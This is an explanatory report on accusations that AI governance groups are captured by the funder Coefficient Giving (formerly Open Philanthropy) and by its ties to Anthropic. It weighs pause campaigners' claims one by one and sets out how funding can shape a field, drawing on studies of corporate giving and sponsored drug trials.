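# Charges that AI governance groups are captured by Open Philanthropy and Anthropic

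## Who funds AI governance work, and who says it has been captured?

AI governance is the work of deciding what rules companies building advanced AI systems should follow, and who should enforce them. Governments pass the rules, but think tanks, research institutes, fellowships and advocacy bodies supply many of the proposals. These groups have little to sell and rely mostly on grants. The best-known funder of groups concerned with catastrophic risks is Coefficient Giving, which was called Open Philanthropy until November 2025. It is a San Francisco organisation that advises rich donors on where to give. Most of the money it has directed comes from Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna, through their foundation, Good Ventures.

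Campaigners for a halt to AI development accuse many governance groups of holding back for fear of losing this money. They also accuse the funder and its circle of being too close to Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. The funder's chief executive, Alexander Berger, rejected the second charge in an interview with Ben Smith (2026), *Coefficient Giving's CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom*, saying "We're definitely not the Anthropic Foundation."

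### The two camps

The groups accused of capture and their accusers belong to the same small community. *The AI Extreme Risk Mitigation Philanthropic Sector*, by Campos and Schiff, describes a set of organisations and donors who fear that advanced AI could do extreme harm, up to human extinction. Many of them have roots in effective altruism, a movement that tries to use reason and evidence to do the most good with money and careers. These organisations and donors disagree about what should be done to address the risk.

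Pause campaigners want governments to stop frontier AI development, meaning the training of the most capable general-purpose systems. Joep Meindertsma founded PauseAI in Utrecht in May 2023. According to Fortune (2026), the name came from an open letter published in March 2023 by the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that is now PauseAI's largest single funder. PauseAI's *Theory of Change* calls for a worldwide halt to frontier development until people know how to do it safely and "under democratic control". PauseAI proposes a binding treaty with verification and a standing body to enforce it. The group is small. *Existential AI safety needs an effective social movement. PauseAI is building it* (da Rui and Fournes) puts its spending at under $600,000 in three years across more than 15 countries. Its largest protest drew 300 people in London.

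PauseAI US is separate from PauseAI and has its own leadership. Holly Elmore, an evolutionary biologist who spent a decade organising within effective altruism, founded it after the 2023 letter. It lobbies officials and organises local groups in support of a treaty, with three staff and a yearly budget of about $440,000. Elmore, who describes being put off by Open Philanthropy, does not speak for PauseAI. The two organisations have fallen out, as shown by the title of a LessWrong discussion, *PauseAI has officially disendorsed PauseAI US*.

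The third member of this camp, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), is much older. Eliezer Yudkowsky founded it in 2000, under another name, to speed up the arrival of human-level AI. Its staff turned to the dangers of AI in 2005. In 2023 MIRI changed its strategy again and began to seek, among other aims, an international agreement to halt progress towards smarter-than-human AI. It now works mostly on public communication and on governance research into how such a halt could operate. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, sets out MIRI researchers' own proposal. The camps therefore differ in what they demand, and a research institute can belong to either.

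The governance groups on the other side of that line work for measures that would apply while development goes on:

- Evaluations: tests of whether a model can do dangerous things, such as help someone build a weapon.
- Reporting duties: obligations on companies to tell a regulator about their most powerful models, or about accidents.
- Liability: rules on who pays when an AI system causes damage.
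- Export controls: limits on which countries can buy the advanced chips that training requires.

None of these rules out a pause. A treaty would need inspectors who can test models and count chips, so someone who eventually wants a pause might reasonably start by developing those abilities. Others in these groups think a pause is unattainable or premature. A group's silence about a pause is therefore weak evidence of anything by itself. But to a campaigner who thinks only a treaty would be adequate, it looks like colleagues refusing to say what they must know.

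Not every pause campaigner blames funders. Da Rui and Fournes argue that no pause exists because politicians face no organised voters who care about the issue. They recall a member of the European Parliament who agreed with them but said she could not act without public support. On their account, even fully independent expert groups would be making no progress toward a pause.

### How a grant happens

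In the familiar picture a group applies and a donor says yes or no. That fits this funder badly. Its staff find most grantees themselves and run open calls only occasionally, according to Coefficient Giving's *Grantmaking Process*, which describes a typical grant in roughly these steps:

1. A staff member, the grant investigator, notices an organisation that might deserve money, talks to it and writes a short note for senior colleagues.
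2. If they are interested, the investigator studies the group for one to three months: what it wants to do, why that would matter, what grants of different sizes would pay for. The group spends about 20 hours answering questions.
3. The investigator writes up the case, and managers and leadership decide whether to recommend the grant. Occasionally this discussion changes the proposal, for instance by narrowing its focus, and the investigator takes the new version back to the group.
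4. Coefficient Giving sends a formal recommendation to whoever holds the money. That may be the Good Ventures Foundation, or a donor-advised fund, which is an account at a charity from which a donor suggests gifts. The holder runs legal checks and decides whether to pay.
5. After payment the investigator checks in, commonly every six months. If the grant is eligible for renewal, a new investigation starts as it nears its end.

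"Open Philanthropy funds X" means that its staff recommended X and somebody else decided to pay. The distinction matters in this dispute because the two groups have different ties. If staff kept pause groups off the list, their views and links to Anthropic need examining. If Moskovitz and Tuna did not want to pay for such groups, the staff's marriages and job offers explain much less.

A donor's preferences can shape grants well before the second decision, which rarely blocks one. More than 99.5 percent of grants that pass step 3 are funded, and in most of the exceptions the grantee itself asked to cancel or postpone. But that figure covers only grants that staff had already chosen to put forward. According to an older Open Philanthropy post, at least 90 percent of a programme officer's grantmaking was to consist of grants that Tuna and Holden Karnofsky, who then led the organisation, could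 easily imagine supporting if they knew more. The remaining grants, up to 10 percent, did not have to meet that test. An officer working under such a rule has the donor in mind from the start, so the donor has little need to veto grants later.

The charges are also hard to check because staff go looking for grantees, so most groups without a grant have no rejection letter to show. Staff may have argued over a pause group and decided against funding it, or they may never have discussed it. Publications may not reveal funding either, because Coefficient Giving's *Frequently Asked Questions (Institutions)* lets research grantees choose whether to name it as a funder. By default, Coefficient Giving does post basic information about each grant on its own website.

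Open Philanthropy began as a partnership between Good Ventures and GiveWell, a charity evaluator, and became independent in June 2017. *The Story Behind Our New Name* (2025) says that for most of the organisation's life its people worked mainly as "outsourced staff for Good Ventures". Outsiders treated the adviser and the donor as the same thing, which the organisation gave as one reason for changing its name to Coefficient Giving on 18 November 2025. It wanted to present itself as an adviser to many donors, and it turned its programmes into funds that others can join.

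By the time Open Philanthropy was renamed Coefficient Giving in 2025, it had directed more than $4 billion since 2014 to global health, farm animal welfare, AI and other causes. Most of that money came from Good Ventures, but other donors supplied over $100 million in 2024 and more than twice that in 2025 before the renaming, according to Coefficient Giving (2025). It is usually safe to assume that Moskovitz and Tuna, the couple behind Good Ventures, paid for a grant made in 2019, but the funder of a 2026 grant has to be checked.

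### Why Anthropic, and not some other company

Dario Amodei and other researchers left OpenAI and founded Anthropic in 2021 because they doubted that OpenAI was on course to develop AI safely. Anthropic has since become one of OpenAI's closest rivals. Its shares began trading on 19 November 2026, after an offering that valued the company at around $1.5 trillion, according to WGCU's *Investors scramble for a piece of AI giant Anthropic in blockbuster IPO* (2026).

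Anthropic built its reputation for caution partly through commitments that outsiders could inspect. Exame's *A Anthropic não é uma empresa de IA segura* (2026) lists the main ones. The company is a public benefit corporation, whose board must legally weigh a public mission against profit. An independent body, the Long-Term Benefit Trust, can elect a majority of that board. In 2023 Anthropic published the first responsible scaling policy, a set of company rules that tie further development to safety measures. The policy included a promise not to train or release models above given levels of risk without matching safeguards, even if competitors carried on. In February 2026 Anthropic dropped the promise to pause unilaterally.

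Some of Anthropic's caution has led to conflict with the government. In November 2026 the company was still in a legal fight with the White House, which wanted it to remove some restrictions on the Defense Department's use of its models, according to The National's *Anthropic IPO not worth 'risking lives of loved ones', petitioners say* (2026).

If the head of an AI policy think tank held shares in Meta, that would plainly be an ordinary commercial interest, to be disclosed and kept at arm's length. People disagree about how to view shares in Anthropic or a job there. Those who think careful frontier developers make everyone safer see joining the company as a way of working on the problem, and may even count a tie to it as a credential. Pause campaigners consider a tie to Anthropic worse than one to a rival. In *Anthropic delenda est*, Elmore argues that Anthropic does the same harm as the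 other AI companies, and also spreads the idea that superintelligence can be built safely so long as Anthropic builds it.

The policies also differ in cost. A pause would stop Anthropic along with everyone else. A law that required roughly what Anthropic already did voluntarily would cost it little and might cost a less careful rival a good deal. Someone with a stake in Anthropic therefore has a financial reason to prefer the law, and may well also believe in it. An outside observer cannot tell from an op-ed which of these motives led someone to write it.

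### What the accusations mean

"Capture" tends to absorb every other complaint in this dispute, so the terms need separating.

A *conflict of interest* is a tie that gives someone a reason to judge differently than their role requires. A teacher who marks her own son's exam has one, even if she marks it fairly.

*Influence* means that funding changes a group's position or what the group says about that position. For example, a couple planning a small wedding might end up inviting two hundred guests because the bride's parents offered to pay.

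With *selection*, the funder picks groups that already hold the position it likes, so its money did not cause them to hold it.

*Self-censorship* is holding back a view for fear of losing money or access, without being told to. For example, a tenant who fears losing a cheap room may never mention the landlord's barking dog, even though the landlord has never asked them to keep quiet about it.

A group has been *captured* when it is no longer able or willing to say things that would harm the interests of whoever it depends on. For example, a village newspaper that gets most of its income from one supermarket's advertisements might stop printing letters about the rats behind the store.

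A funder may choose groups that already agree with it (selection), or its money may change what they say (influence). These are the hardest pair to tell apart because both leave funded groups agreeing with their funder. Distinguishing them requires knowing what a group would have said without the money, which nobody can observe. The closest substitute is what it said before its first grant. Selection can still do damage, because public debate tilts when one school of thought has offices and salaries and the other relies on volunteers, even if nobody changes their mind. Giving funded groups more independence would not fix this, because the problem is how the funder distributes its money.

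Ties, conflicts of interest and changes to a group's work each require different evidence. Ties are often on the public record. For example, Karnofsky disclosed in *We're Not Ready* that he is married to Anthropic's president and has a financial interest in the company through her. Whether a tie amounts to a conflict of interest depends on what the person decides in their job. Neither a tie nor a conflict of interest shows that a governance group changed anything it wrote. Showing that requires drafts, dated statements or people who say what they left out.

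### Main dates

- **March 2023:** An open letter calls for a six-month pause on training AI systems more powerful than GPT-4.
- **2023:** Elmore approaches Open Philanthropy about pause advocacy and, by her account in *Thoughts on my relationship to EA*, gets "nonsensical reasons" for a refusal.
- **2025:** Karnofsky joins Anthropic.
- **18 November 2025:** Open Philanthropy becomes Coefficient Giving.
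- **8 September 2026:** Jacob Coxon, an Anthropic researcher, announces his resignation over safety, as Fortune (2026) reported.
- **18 November 2026:** The Center for AI Safety, a US non-profit, publishes a statement that "Anthropic is not a safe AI company", with signatories who want AI slowed and others who want it faster, according to Mint's *Anthropic is not a safe AI company?*

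## What exactly do pause campaigners allege?

Holly Elmore of PauseAI US makes the strongest charge, that Open Philanthropy rejected a pause because the funder serves Anthropic's interests. Other critics make milder claims, or criticize Anthropic itself and mention the funder mostly in passing. Documents support some of these claims, others rest on guesswork, and at least one is wrong, but people often repeat them all as a single accusation.

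### What happened in 2023

Elmore gave a fuller account than her written one in *Let's CALL OUT the AI Doom “Enablers” Joining OpenAI & Anthropic*, an August 2026 interview with Liron Shapira, who hosts the podcast Doom Debates and belongs to PauseAI US. Before she took up pause advocacy, Elmore worked at Rethink Priorities, a research organisation whose main client, she says, was Open Philanthropy. So she knew how to bring the funder a new idea, which usually began with discussing a "cause area", meaning a problem that might deserve money. Open Philanthropy paid for short first investigations of many such areas, some of which Elmore thought bizarre. She had pitched cause areas on other people's behalf before, but when she pitched the pause, staff told her they could not pursue it.

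She calls their reasons nonsensical and says that some of what they told her was untrue. But she did not give the reasons in her written account or when Shapira raised the subject. This is a serious gap because a protest organiser might well dismiss a reason that plenty of other people would find sensible, for example if a grantmaker had told her that street protests would make officials take the whole field less seriously.

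Elmore connected the refusal to Anthropic only later. In a fundraising post from the end of 2025, she wrote that she now knew staff had acted as they did because they "serve Anthropic's interests", and that they had lied to make her drop the idea. In June 2025 she had explained her trouble with funders differently. In *Holly_Elmore's Quick takes* (Elmore, 2022), a thread of short notes she has added to for years, she complained about influential people who denied her grant applications because they disliked protests. She didn't name Open Philanthropy there and may have had others in mind, so the two statements don't flatly contradict each other. Still, a dislike of protests would be enough to explain a refusal without Anthropic's involvement.

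Much of Elmore's evidence for the Anthropic explanation also dates from after 2023. She points out that Holden Karnofsky now works at the company, and that people who used to deny any connection with it have since taken jobs there. She called Carlsmith a sellout when he left Open Philanthropy for Anthropic. These moves might reveal a loyalty that these people already had when Elmore was turned down in 2023, but they might equally reflect a change of mind or a good job offer two years later.

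Under the fundraising post, one commenter took PauseAI US's "fundraising challenges" as a sign that the major funders were not particularly excited about the group. Elmore objected that PauseAI US had other backers, including the Future of Life Institute, and that Open Philanthropy had given her the runaround because it wanted Anthropic to win. She thought her group's finances were probably healthier than those of most charities in effective altruism, which she said get all their money from Open Philanthropy and one other fund. The commenter withdrew the remark and clarified that a decision not to fund a group could reflect anything from strong opposition to a judgement that the group fell just short of the bar.

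### "Our player"

In the interview, Elmore said she had later learned that people at Open Philanthropy privately call Anthropic "our player". She did not say who had told her, who used the phrase or when. This is second-hand testimony from an unnamed source, so it is of little use as evidence to an outsider. If somebody did say it, that would be good evidence that they preferred Anthropic to its rivals. Many people who fear AI do prefer Anthropic, because they think the most careful company should lead. Showing that this preference decided which groups got grants would take more evidence.

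Her claim about recruitment is easier to examine. It goes roughly like this:

1. Open Philanthropy's spending on technical safety, meaning research into making AI systems behave as intended, went entirely towards drawing people into certain kinds of research problem.
2. 80,000 Hours, a careers charity that Elmore describes as closely related to the funder, recommended OpenAI and Anthropic as the good places to do that research.
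3. People who take this route end up almost entirely in industry.
4. So the grants help to staff Anthropic, and Elmore thinks that the funder means them to.

When Ben Goldhaber moved from FAR AI, a safety lab, to Coefficient Giving, she asked on Twitter whether the move was Coefficient Giving's "latest attempt to gather talent for Anthropic".

Someone could check the third step by looking up where the people whose training the funder paid for now work. Elmore gave Shapira no such count, and a high number wouldn't by itself prove the fourth step. In a town with one hospital, most nurses who trained on a scholarship will work there, whatever the donor intended. Only a few companies have the most capable models, and Elmore herself complains that outside researchers depend on those companies for access. Safety researchers would probably go to work for them even if every funder disliked Anthropic.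 Still, a grant that trains Anthropic's future staff saves the company money whether or not anyone intended it, and critics may need only this weaker claim.

Elmore also told Shapira that the funder once had two seats on OpenAI's board, held by Helen Toner and Tasha McCauley, and that it turned to Anthropic after losing them. Fortune (2025), in an article on Karnofsky's move to Anthropic, reported that he served on OpenAI's board from 2017 to 2021, so the funder did have a presence there. But Elmore cited no evidence that Toner and McCauley represented the funder.

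### Did Moskovitz put up $500 or $700 million?

Elmore said that Dustin Moskovitz gave "either five hundred or seven hundred million dollars" to start Anthropic. He can't have given that much, because even the lower figure is four times the size of Anthropic's whole first funding round. Anthropic (2021) announced that round on 28 May 2021 and put the total at $124 million from all investors. Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, led the round, and Moskovitz and former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt were among the other participants. Anthropic did not say how much each investor paid.

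Anthropic raised another $580 million about a year later. Sam Bankman-Fried, who ran the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, led that round. The company named five other participants, and Moskovitz was not among them.

Elmore's numbers could have come from at least three places. FTX invested $500 million in Anthropic, according to Fortune, and she may have attributed that investment to Moskovitz by mistake. The two rounds add up to $704 million, which is close to her higher figure. Or she may have been thinking of the later value of Moskovitz's shares: Fortune (2025), in a profile of Moskovitz and Cari Tuna, wrote that the couple had moved a $500 million stake in Anthropic into a nonprofit vehicle. This last explanation seems the most likely for the lower figure, since it matches both the person and the amount. A stake worth $500 million after years of growth may have cost a small fraction of that.

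Moskovitz was a much smaller founding backer than Elmore says, and someone else led the round. But he bought shares rather than "giving" the money, and shareholders, unlike donors, gain when the company does well. In this respect, the facts support a charge of conflict of interest more than Elmore's version does.

### Ellen's case against Anthropic's founders

Remmelt Ellen, who has supported research teams at a training programme called AI Safety Camp, published a long essay in 2025 that critics of Open Philanthropy often have in mind. It mainly criticises Anthropic's leadership. Ellen follows eight people who worked together at OpenAI and went on to found, lead or advise Anthropic. He calls them "moderate accelerationists", meaning people who sped up AI development while giving safety as their reason. He says the essay is not a balanced analysis and that it leaves out good things these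 people did.

The argument starts before Anthropic existed, when Dario Amodei co-led the OpenAI team that built the language models GPT-2 and GPT-3. Drawing on a book by the journalist Karen Hao, Ellen says Amodei wanted to train GPT-3 on all ten thousand chips of a new Microsoft supercomputer at once, while some colleagues argued for growing the models gradually. Amodei planned to get ahead, hold back the release, and use the lead to make the model safe. But OpenAI soon sold access to GPT-3, and rival laboratories noticed. Amodei's team also published its findings on how models improve with more data and computing power, which Ellen thinks gave competitors a recipe. Ellen guesses that OpenAI brought a product like ChatGPT forward by at least a few years.

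Hao's reporting supports much of the sequence of events. But the effect on the pace of AI depends on what Google and others would have done if Amodei's group had refused. Ellen thinks they would have held off for a long time, noting that Google's leaders did not strongly back large language models until ChatGPT alarmed them. Amodei's group assumed that someone else would soon have done the same thing.

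Ellen also objects to what Anthropic did once it was a company, including its race to release better products, its contracts with the US military, and its habit of campaigning about dangers that cost it little to address. His objection most relevant to governance groups concerns SB 1047, a California bill that would have required developers of the largest models to take reasonable care to prevent catastrophes. The first draft would have let the state sue a company over an inadequate safety plan even if nothing had yet gone wrong. Anthropic asked legislators to remove that provision and instead hold companies responsible after a disaster. It gave the bill lukewarm support after amendments, and the governor vetoed it. Anthropic said in a public letter that best practice in AI safety was too new to write into law, but Ellen thinks the company wanted to avoid being held to account.

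The funders play a minor part in Ellen's account. He writes that Karnofsky advised Moskovitz to invest in Anthropic, but gives no source. He says that Karnofsky shared a home with Dario and Daniela Amodei when Karnofsky recommended a $30 million grant to OpenAI in 2017, and that the grant kept OpenAI running and reassured safety researchers who had doubts about the company. He also mentions a $55 million grant, again through Karnofsky, to Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a think tank whose founder, Jason Matheny, was later a trustee of Anthropic.

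Ellen doesn't conclude from this that the funder works for Anthropic. He describes a pattern that he thinks has happened three times, with DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic. Founders say they are worried about safety, and people who share the worry give them money and engineers. The company then comes to depend on much larger investors, and the early supporters lose whatever influence they had. On this view, Moskovitz and Karnofsky were wrong to trust the founders. Elmore thinks they knew what they were doing and are still doing it. If Ellen is right, they should sooner or later become willing to pay for criticism of the company, whereas the loyal allies Elmore describes should not.

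Tallinn, who led the first round, has answered critics of his investment. He said his policy is roughly to invest in AI and spend the proceeds on AI safety, and that Moskovitz's has been similar in practice. He accepted that investing can look like approval, and said this made him hesitate at the time.

### Are people in governance afraid to say "pause"?

Pause campaigners accuse the staff of governance groups of keeping quiet. Disputes with a funder or a company are not in themselves evidence about these groups. In her June 2025 notes, Elmore wrote of the fear she saw in people's eyes when they considered going against AI companies or losing their "legitimacy".

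Several people who replied to her agreed, at least in part. Esben Kran, a technical researcher, wrote that the policy professionals he meets are "infinitely scared" to mention extinction risk or a pause, and invited insiders to correct him. Chris Leong thought many people in AI governance lack courage, but doubted comments like Elmore's would change this. Daniel Kokotajlo said he had struggled with the problem himself, especially while at OpenAI, and that money, status and peer pressure affect even people who believe they are immune.

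This testimony about self-censorship comes from people who know the field and deserves some weight. But Elmore wrote about the companies and the inner circle, and Kran thought policy staff were staying quiet to gain power. Neither described fear of Open Philanthropy. A think-tank researcher may avoid the word "pause" because she expects a minister's office to stop returning her calls, and she would worry about that even if thousands of small donors paid her salary. Kran also named no organisation, so his observation is hard to check.

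Elmore did mention funding in the discussion under her fundraising post, where she told a commenter that people at the top of effective altruism affect how well others can think, partly through whom they fund and whom they treat as an expert. Another commenter, who had muted her on social media and disagreed with most of the post, granted that it seemed unhelpful to have one main funder that people want to please. He added that he had never taken its money and didn't think he adjusted his opinions to suit it. A different critic on the same family of forums makes the narrower complaint that Open Philanthropy is reluctant to fund anyone who tries to stop the AI companies, and that its staff have friends at Anthropic and might profit from faster AI. This critic describes a conflict of interest but leaves open whether it determined any of Open Philanthropy's decisions.

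Not everyone who wants a pause shares Elmore's accusation. She told Shapira that her organisation and MIRI have the same highest goal, an international treaty, but the list of her public quarrels that accompanies the interview includes MIRI and its founder, Eliezer Yudkowsky. Da Rui and Fournes, writing for PauseAI, say there is no pause because politicians face no organised voters. One commenter said the opinions in Elmore's post mostly didn't match those of the people they had met at PauseAI.

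### The claims one by one

| Claim | Who makes it | Kind of support | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open Philanthropy declined to explore pause advocacy in 2023 | Elmore | First-hand testimony | Documented only by her account |
| It declined because it serves Anthropic's interests | Elmore | Inference from ties and later job moves | Disputed |
| Its staff privately call Anthropic "our player" | Elmore, to Shapira | Second-hand testimony | Unsupported |
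| Its technical safety grants are meant to recruit for Anthropic | Elmore, to Shapira | Inference from where people work | Unsupported as to intent |
| Toner and McCauley held OpenAI board seats for the funder | Elmore, to Shapira | Her statement | Unsupported; Karnofsky's own seat is documented |
| Moskovitz gave $500 or $700 million to start Anthropic | Elmore, to Shapira | Her recollection | Wrong |
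| Moskovitz invested in Anthropic's first round | Ellen | Document: Anthropic's announcement | Documented |
| Karnofsky advised him to invest | Ellen | His statement, without a source | Unsupported |
| Anthropic tried to weaken SB 1047 | Ellen | Document: the company's letter | Documented; its motive is disputed |
| Anthropic's founders sped up AI development | Ellen | Reporting, plus inference about what rivals would have done | Disputed |
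| Policy staff are afraid to say "pause" | Kran, Elmore | Testimony | Unsupported by any named case |

### Is this only a disagreement about tactics?

One commenter on the fundraising post offered what they called a more mundane way to understand the dispute. They said people disagree about how well a pause movement would work, how the public would receive it, how much useful safety work can happen inside AI companies, and probably how likely AI is to kill everyone. The commenter argued that these questions are hard enough that reasonable people will reach very different answers, even if none of them are controlled by Anthropic.

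Elmore answered that the disagreement goes much deeper. In her view, effective altruists take for granted that AI safety requires good relations with the companies, and most of their objections to a pause come from fear for their reputation and access. She added that they judge a pause campaign as all or nothing, but that a movement that never won a treaty could still shift opinion and make weaker safety measures easier to pass. The commenter denied holding either view, and asked what PauseAI's advocacy had achieved so far and what its downsides had been.

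Her answer weakens the mundane explanation less than she seems to think. Somebody who wants to keep access to the companies because they believe the work inside matters is acting on one of the estimates the commenter listed. But the commenter's explanation doesn't rule out motive either. A person whose friends work at Anthropic, and who might like to work there too, will be tempted to overestimate how much good safety researchers can do there, and could do so with complete sincerity.

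Some of the objections to a pause are substantive. In the replies to Elmore's notes, a commenter called Denkenberger cited the researcher Carl Shulman. Elmore said Shulman had since told her he meant only unilateral pauses, which PauseAI does not ask for. Denkenberger then quoted him at length. Shulman thinks a pause would do more good later, when the systems are more dangerous, and that an early voluntary pause could use up the chance. He also thinks it would use a lot of political capital for what it achieved. He would be more favourable to a binding agreement among the great powers. This partly meets Elmore's own demand, and the remaining difference is largely about timing and political capital.

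Effective altruists in general don't seem to oppose a pause either, judging by a survey of their forum's users. A commenter on another of Elmore's posts quoted the results, in which 26 percent wanted some form of pause now, 21 percent wanted one if a particular event or threshold came, and 13 percent wanted nobody ever to build human-level AI. Only 5 percent wanted to speed up. Elmore says her complaint is with the influential people in the San Francisco Bay Area and Washington, and we can't learn their views from the survey. Someone can also favour a pause but doubt that a particular protest group is a good use of a grant.

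Towards the end of the interview, Shapira suggested a reading of Elmore's complaint that didn't involve loyalty to Anthropic. He said the people she criticises might be hedging between a pause and Anthropic managing things well, and neglecting the urgent job of stopping AI as a result. Elmore said she didn't approve of that kind of hedging.

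## How can a funder change a group's position without giving an order?

Each of the pause campaigners' charges could be true even if Open Philanthropy never ordered a governance group to drop a position. Donors rarely need to give such orders, because funding can shift a field towards their views in at least four other ways. Some of these work without anyone changing what they say.

### Four ways it can happen

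Suppose a rich donor worries about AI but thinks a pause is a bad idea. She starts giving money in a field of ten policy groups with two staff each. Five of the groups want a pause and five want testing and reporting rules.

The funder begins with *selection*. She reads what the groups have published and funds the five that want rules. They agree with her, but they already held that view before they met her.

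*Uneven growth* follows. Each funded group hires eight more people, while the pause groups stay at two each. Opinion in the field used to split evenly, but now 50 of its 60 staff want rules, even though nobody has changed their mind. A minister's adviser who calls around for advice will mostly hear about testing and reporting, a graduate who needs a salary will apply where there are jobs, and some of the pause groups will give up.

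*Self-censorship* can start once a group depends on the money. For example, a researcher at a funded group might become convinced that a pause is necessary and want to write a report about it. Her director knows the grant comes up for renewal in the spring, guesses that the donor would hate the report, and suggests another topic. The donor never hears about the conversation, so if the director guessed wrong, nobody corrects him.

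A *shared outlook* takes longer to form, and a person can acquire one without receiving a grant. The donor's advisers and the groups' staff went through the same fellowships, and some of them share houses. A newcomer who favours a pause finds that everyone she admires thinks the idea is naive. After a year or two, she sincerely agrees. James Kwak calls a similar process in banking "cultural capture", where regulators come to share the beliefs of the industry they oversee.

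| What an observer would see | Selection | Uneven growth | Self-censorship | Shared outlook |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A group's position before and after its first grant | The same | The same | Quieter afterwards, on subjects the donor cares about | Gradual drift that follows friendships and hiring more than grant dates |
| What staff say in private | Matches what they publish | Matches what they publish | Differs from what they publish | Matches what they publish |
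| What happens when the money ends | Same views, less output | Funded groups shrink and the balance slowly returns | People speak up | Same views |
| People in the field who take no money | Disagree as much as ever | Disagree, but few people hear them | Speak more freely | Mostly agree with those who do |

Self-censorship counts as capture because the group is no longer willing to say things its donor would dislike. Selection and uneven growth shift the balance of views in the field without capturing any group, since every group in the example still says what it believes.

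A shared outlook is harder to classify. The newcomer isn't holding anything back, and people who read the same books often agree without anyone having captured them. But if a group depends on a donor, recruits from the donor's circle, and no longer has anyone who could imagine that circle being wrong, it is as useless a critic as a frightened group. It seems fair to call such a group captured.

One mechanism can also lead to another. For example, uneven growth can produce influence if a pause group sees similar groups hiring and softens its demands to qualify for a grant.

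### Corporate gifts and comments to regulators

Some of the best evidence on donors' influence comes from donations by American companies. US federal agencies have to publish proposed rules and consider public comments on them. Officials tend to trust a nonprofit's comment more than a company's because they assume the nonprofit has no stake in the company's profits. *Hall of Mirrors* (Bertrand, Bombardini and colleagues, 2021) examines what happens to these comments when a company has given the nonprofit money.

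They matched comments from 2003 to 2016 with tax records of grants by corporate foundations. Their sample had 892 large companies that had commented at least once and about 11,000 nonprofits that had both commented and received a grant from one of the foundations.

A simple correlation between gifts and comments would show very little. A drug company's foundation will probably support health charities, and both the company and the charities will comment on health rules. To get round this, Bertrand and colleagues compared each pair of company and nonprofit with the same pair in other years:

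$$CC_{fgt} = \beta_0 + \beta_1 D_{fg,t-1} + \delta_{fg} + \delta_t + \varepsilon_{fgt}$$

Here $CC_{fgt}$ is 1 if firm $f$ and grantee $g$ commented on the same rule in year $t$, and 0 otherwise. $D_{fg,t-1}$ is 1 if the firm gave the grantee money in that year or the year before. $\delta_{fg}$ accounts for the pair's usual tendency to comment on the same things, $\delta_t$ accounts for anything specific to the year, and $\varepsilon_{fgt}$ is the remainder. So $\beta_1$ measures how much more likely than usual the pair is to comment together just after a gift.

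A recent gift raised that likelihood by 76 percent. The base rate is only 0.175 percent, because most companies and nonprofits have nothing to do with each other, so the increase is about 0.13 percentage points. The relative increase fell to 46 percent when the researchers also allowed for changes at each company and each nonprofit from year to year. In that stricter version, gifts made in the year after a comment showed no such association, which counts against the idea that the two organisations were just becoming closer.

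The evidence on what the nonprofits wrote is weaker. Bertrand and colleagues used software to compare the vocabulary of the comments, and found that after a gift, a pair's comments were 6.1 percent of a standard deviation more similar than usual for that pair. The effect is small and statistically significant only at the 10 percent level.

They also measured how negative each comment was about the proposed rule, to check that nonprofits weren't using a company's vocabulary to argue against that company, and found no sign of this. But a nonprofit's tone was no closer to the company's after a gift, so the study has better evidence that money affects which subjects a group takes up than that it changes what the group concludes about them.

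Regulators seem to have taken grantees' comments into account. When a company's recent grantee had also commented, the agency's published discussion of the final rule was 0.16 standard deviations closer to the company's own comment. Agencies that regularly name commenters cited such companies 33 percent more often.

Bertrand and colleagues offer two explanations for this. In the first, which they call "comments for sale", a nonprofit changes what it writes in return for money. In the second, a company notices that a nonprofit already agrees with it about a rule under discussion, and pays so that the nonprofit can afford to comment. The study compares each pair of company and nonprofit with itself over time, which rules out lasting agreement between them as the cause, but not agreement that arises over one rule in one year. The researchers seem to doubt that companies aim their gifts so precisely,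 but concede that it is possible.

The nonprofits commented more after a gift, whereas pause campaigners accuse AI governance groups of saying too little, and a group that stays silent leaves no comment to analyse. Bertrand and colleagues considered whether companies were paying experts "hush money", and thought that the pattern of gifts to nonprofits with relevant expertise might help rule this out. They also found that research and policy organisations, the nearest equivalent to AI governance groups, comment more than other nonprofits but respond less to donations, though the difference in response is marginally significant at best.

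*Hall of Mirrors* describes an association of children's dentists that had called soft drinks "a significant factor" in tooth decay. After Coca-Cola's foundation gave it $1 million, supposedly without conditions, the association described the evidence as "unclear". In another of the paper's cases, Save the Children stopped campaigning for taxes on sugary drinks in 2010, after receiving more than $5 million from Coca-Cola and PepsiCo in 2009.

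The coal company Peabody stopped giving to the St. Louis branch of the NAACP, the civil rights organisation, after the branch criticised fossil fuels in comments to the Environmental Protection Agency. According to the NAACP, when the branch president asked about the missing grant, the company replied, "We only give money to our friends". Nobody had told the branch what to write, but a single withdrawn grant can spread self-censorship because other branches that hear about it will know what to leave out.

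These cases come closer to showing influence because the group's earlier position is on record. They don't show how common such influence is, since journalists and campaigners look for cases where something went wrong.

### Sponsors and drug trials

Medicine has the largest body of research on whether money affects findings. Cochrane's *Industry sponsorship and research outcome*, a 2017 review by Lundh and colleagues, combined 75 papers comparing industry-sponsored drug and medical device studies with studies that had other funding. Those papers covered more than 8,000 trials, according to *Epistemic Corruption, the Pharmaceutical Industry, and the Body of Medical Science*.

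Industry-sponsored studies were 1.27 times as likely as independent studies to find that the sponsor's product worked (95 percent confidence interval 1.17 to 1.37). If 50 of every 100 independent trials favoured a drug, about 64 of every 100 company trials would. Company studies were also 1.34 times as likely to reach a favourable overall conclusion (1.19 to 1.51), though Lundh and colleagues rated the evidence for this as low quality. They didn't find that company trials did worse on the standard checks for bias, and company trials did better on the check of whether a trial properly hid which treatment each patient was getting.

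These figures could reflect selection, influence or both. A company may pay for trials mainly when it already expects its drug to do well, so its trials would come out better even if the money influenced no one. The review also found that the conclusions of industry-sponsored studies matched their own results less often than those of other studies (a risk ratio of 0.83, from six papers). Selection is harder to defend as an explanation for this, because picking better drugs should improve results and conclusions together.

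Oostrom (2024), in *Funding of Clinical Trials and Reported Drug Efficacy*, removed most of the selection by looking at antidepressants and antipsychotics, where different sponsors had often tested the same drugs against each other. Wyeth, for instance, was the sole funder of fourteen trials comparing its antidepressant Effexor with Eli Lilly's Prozac, and Effexor did better in twelve. Effexor did better in one of the three trials with other funding.

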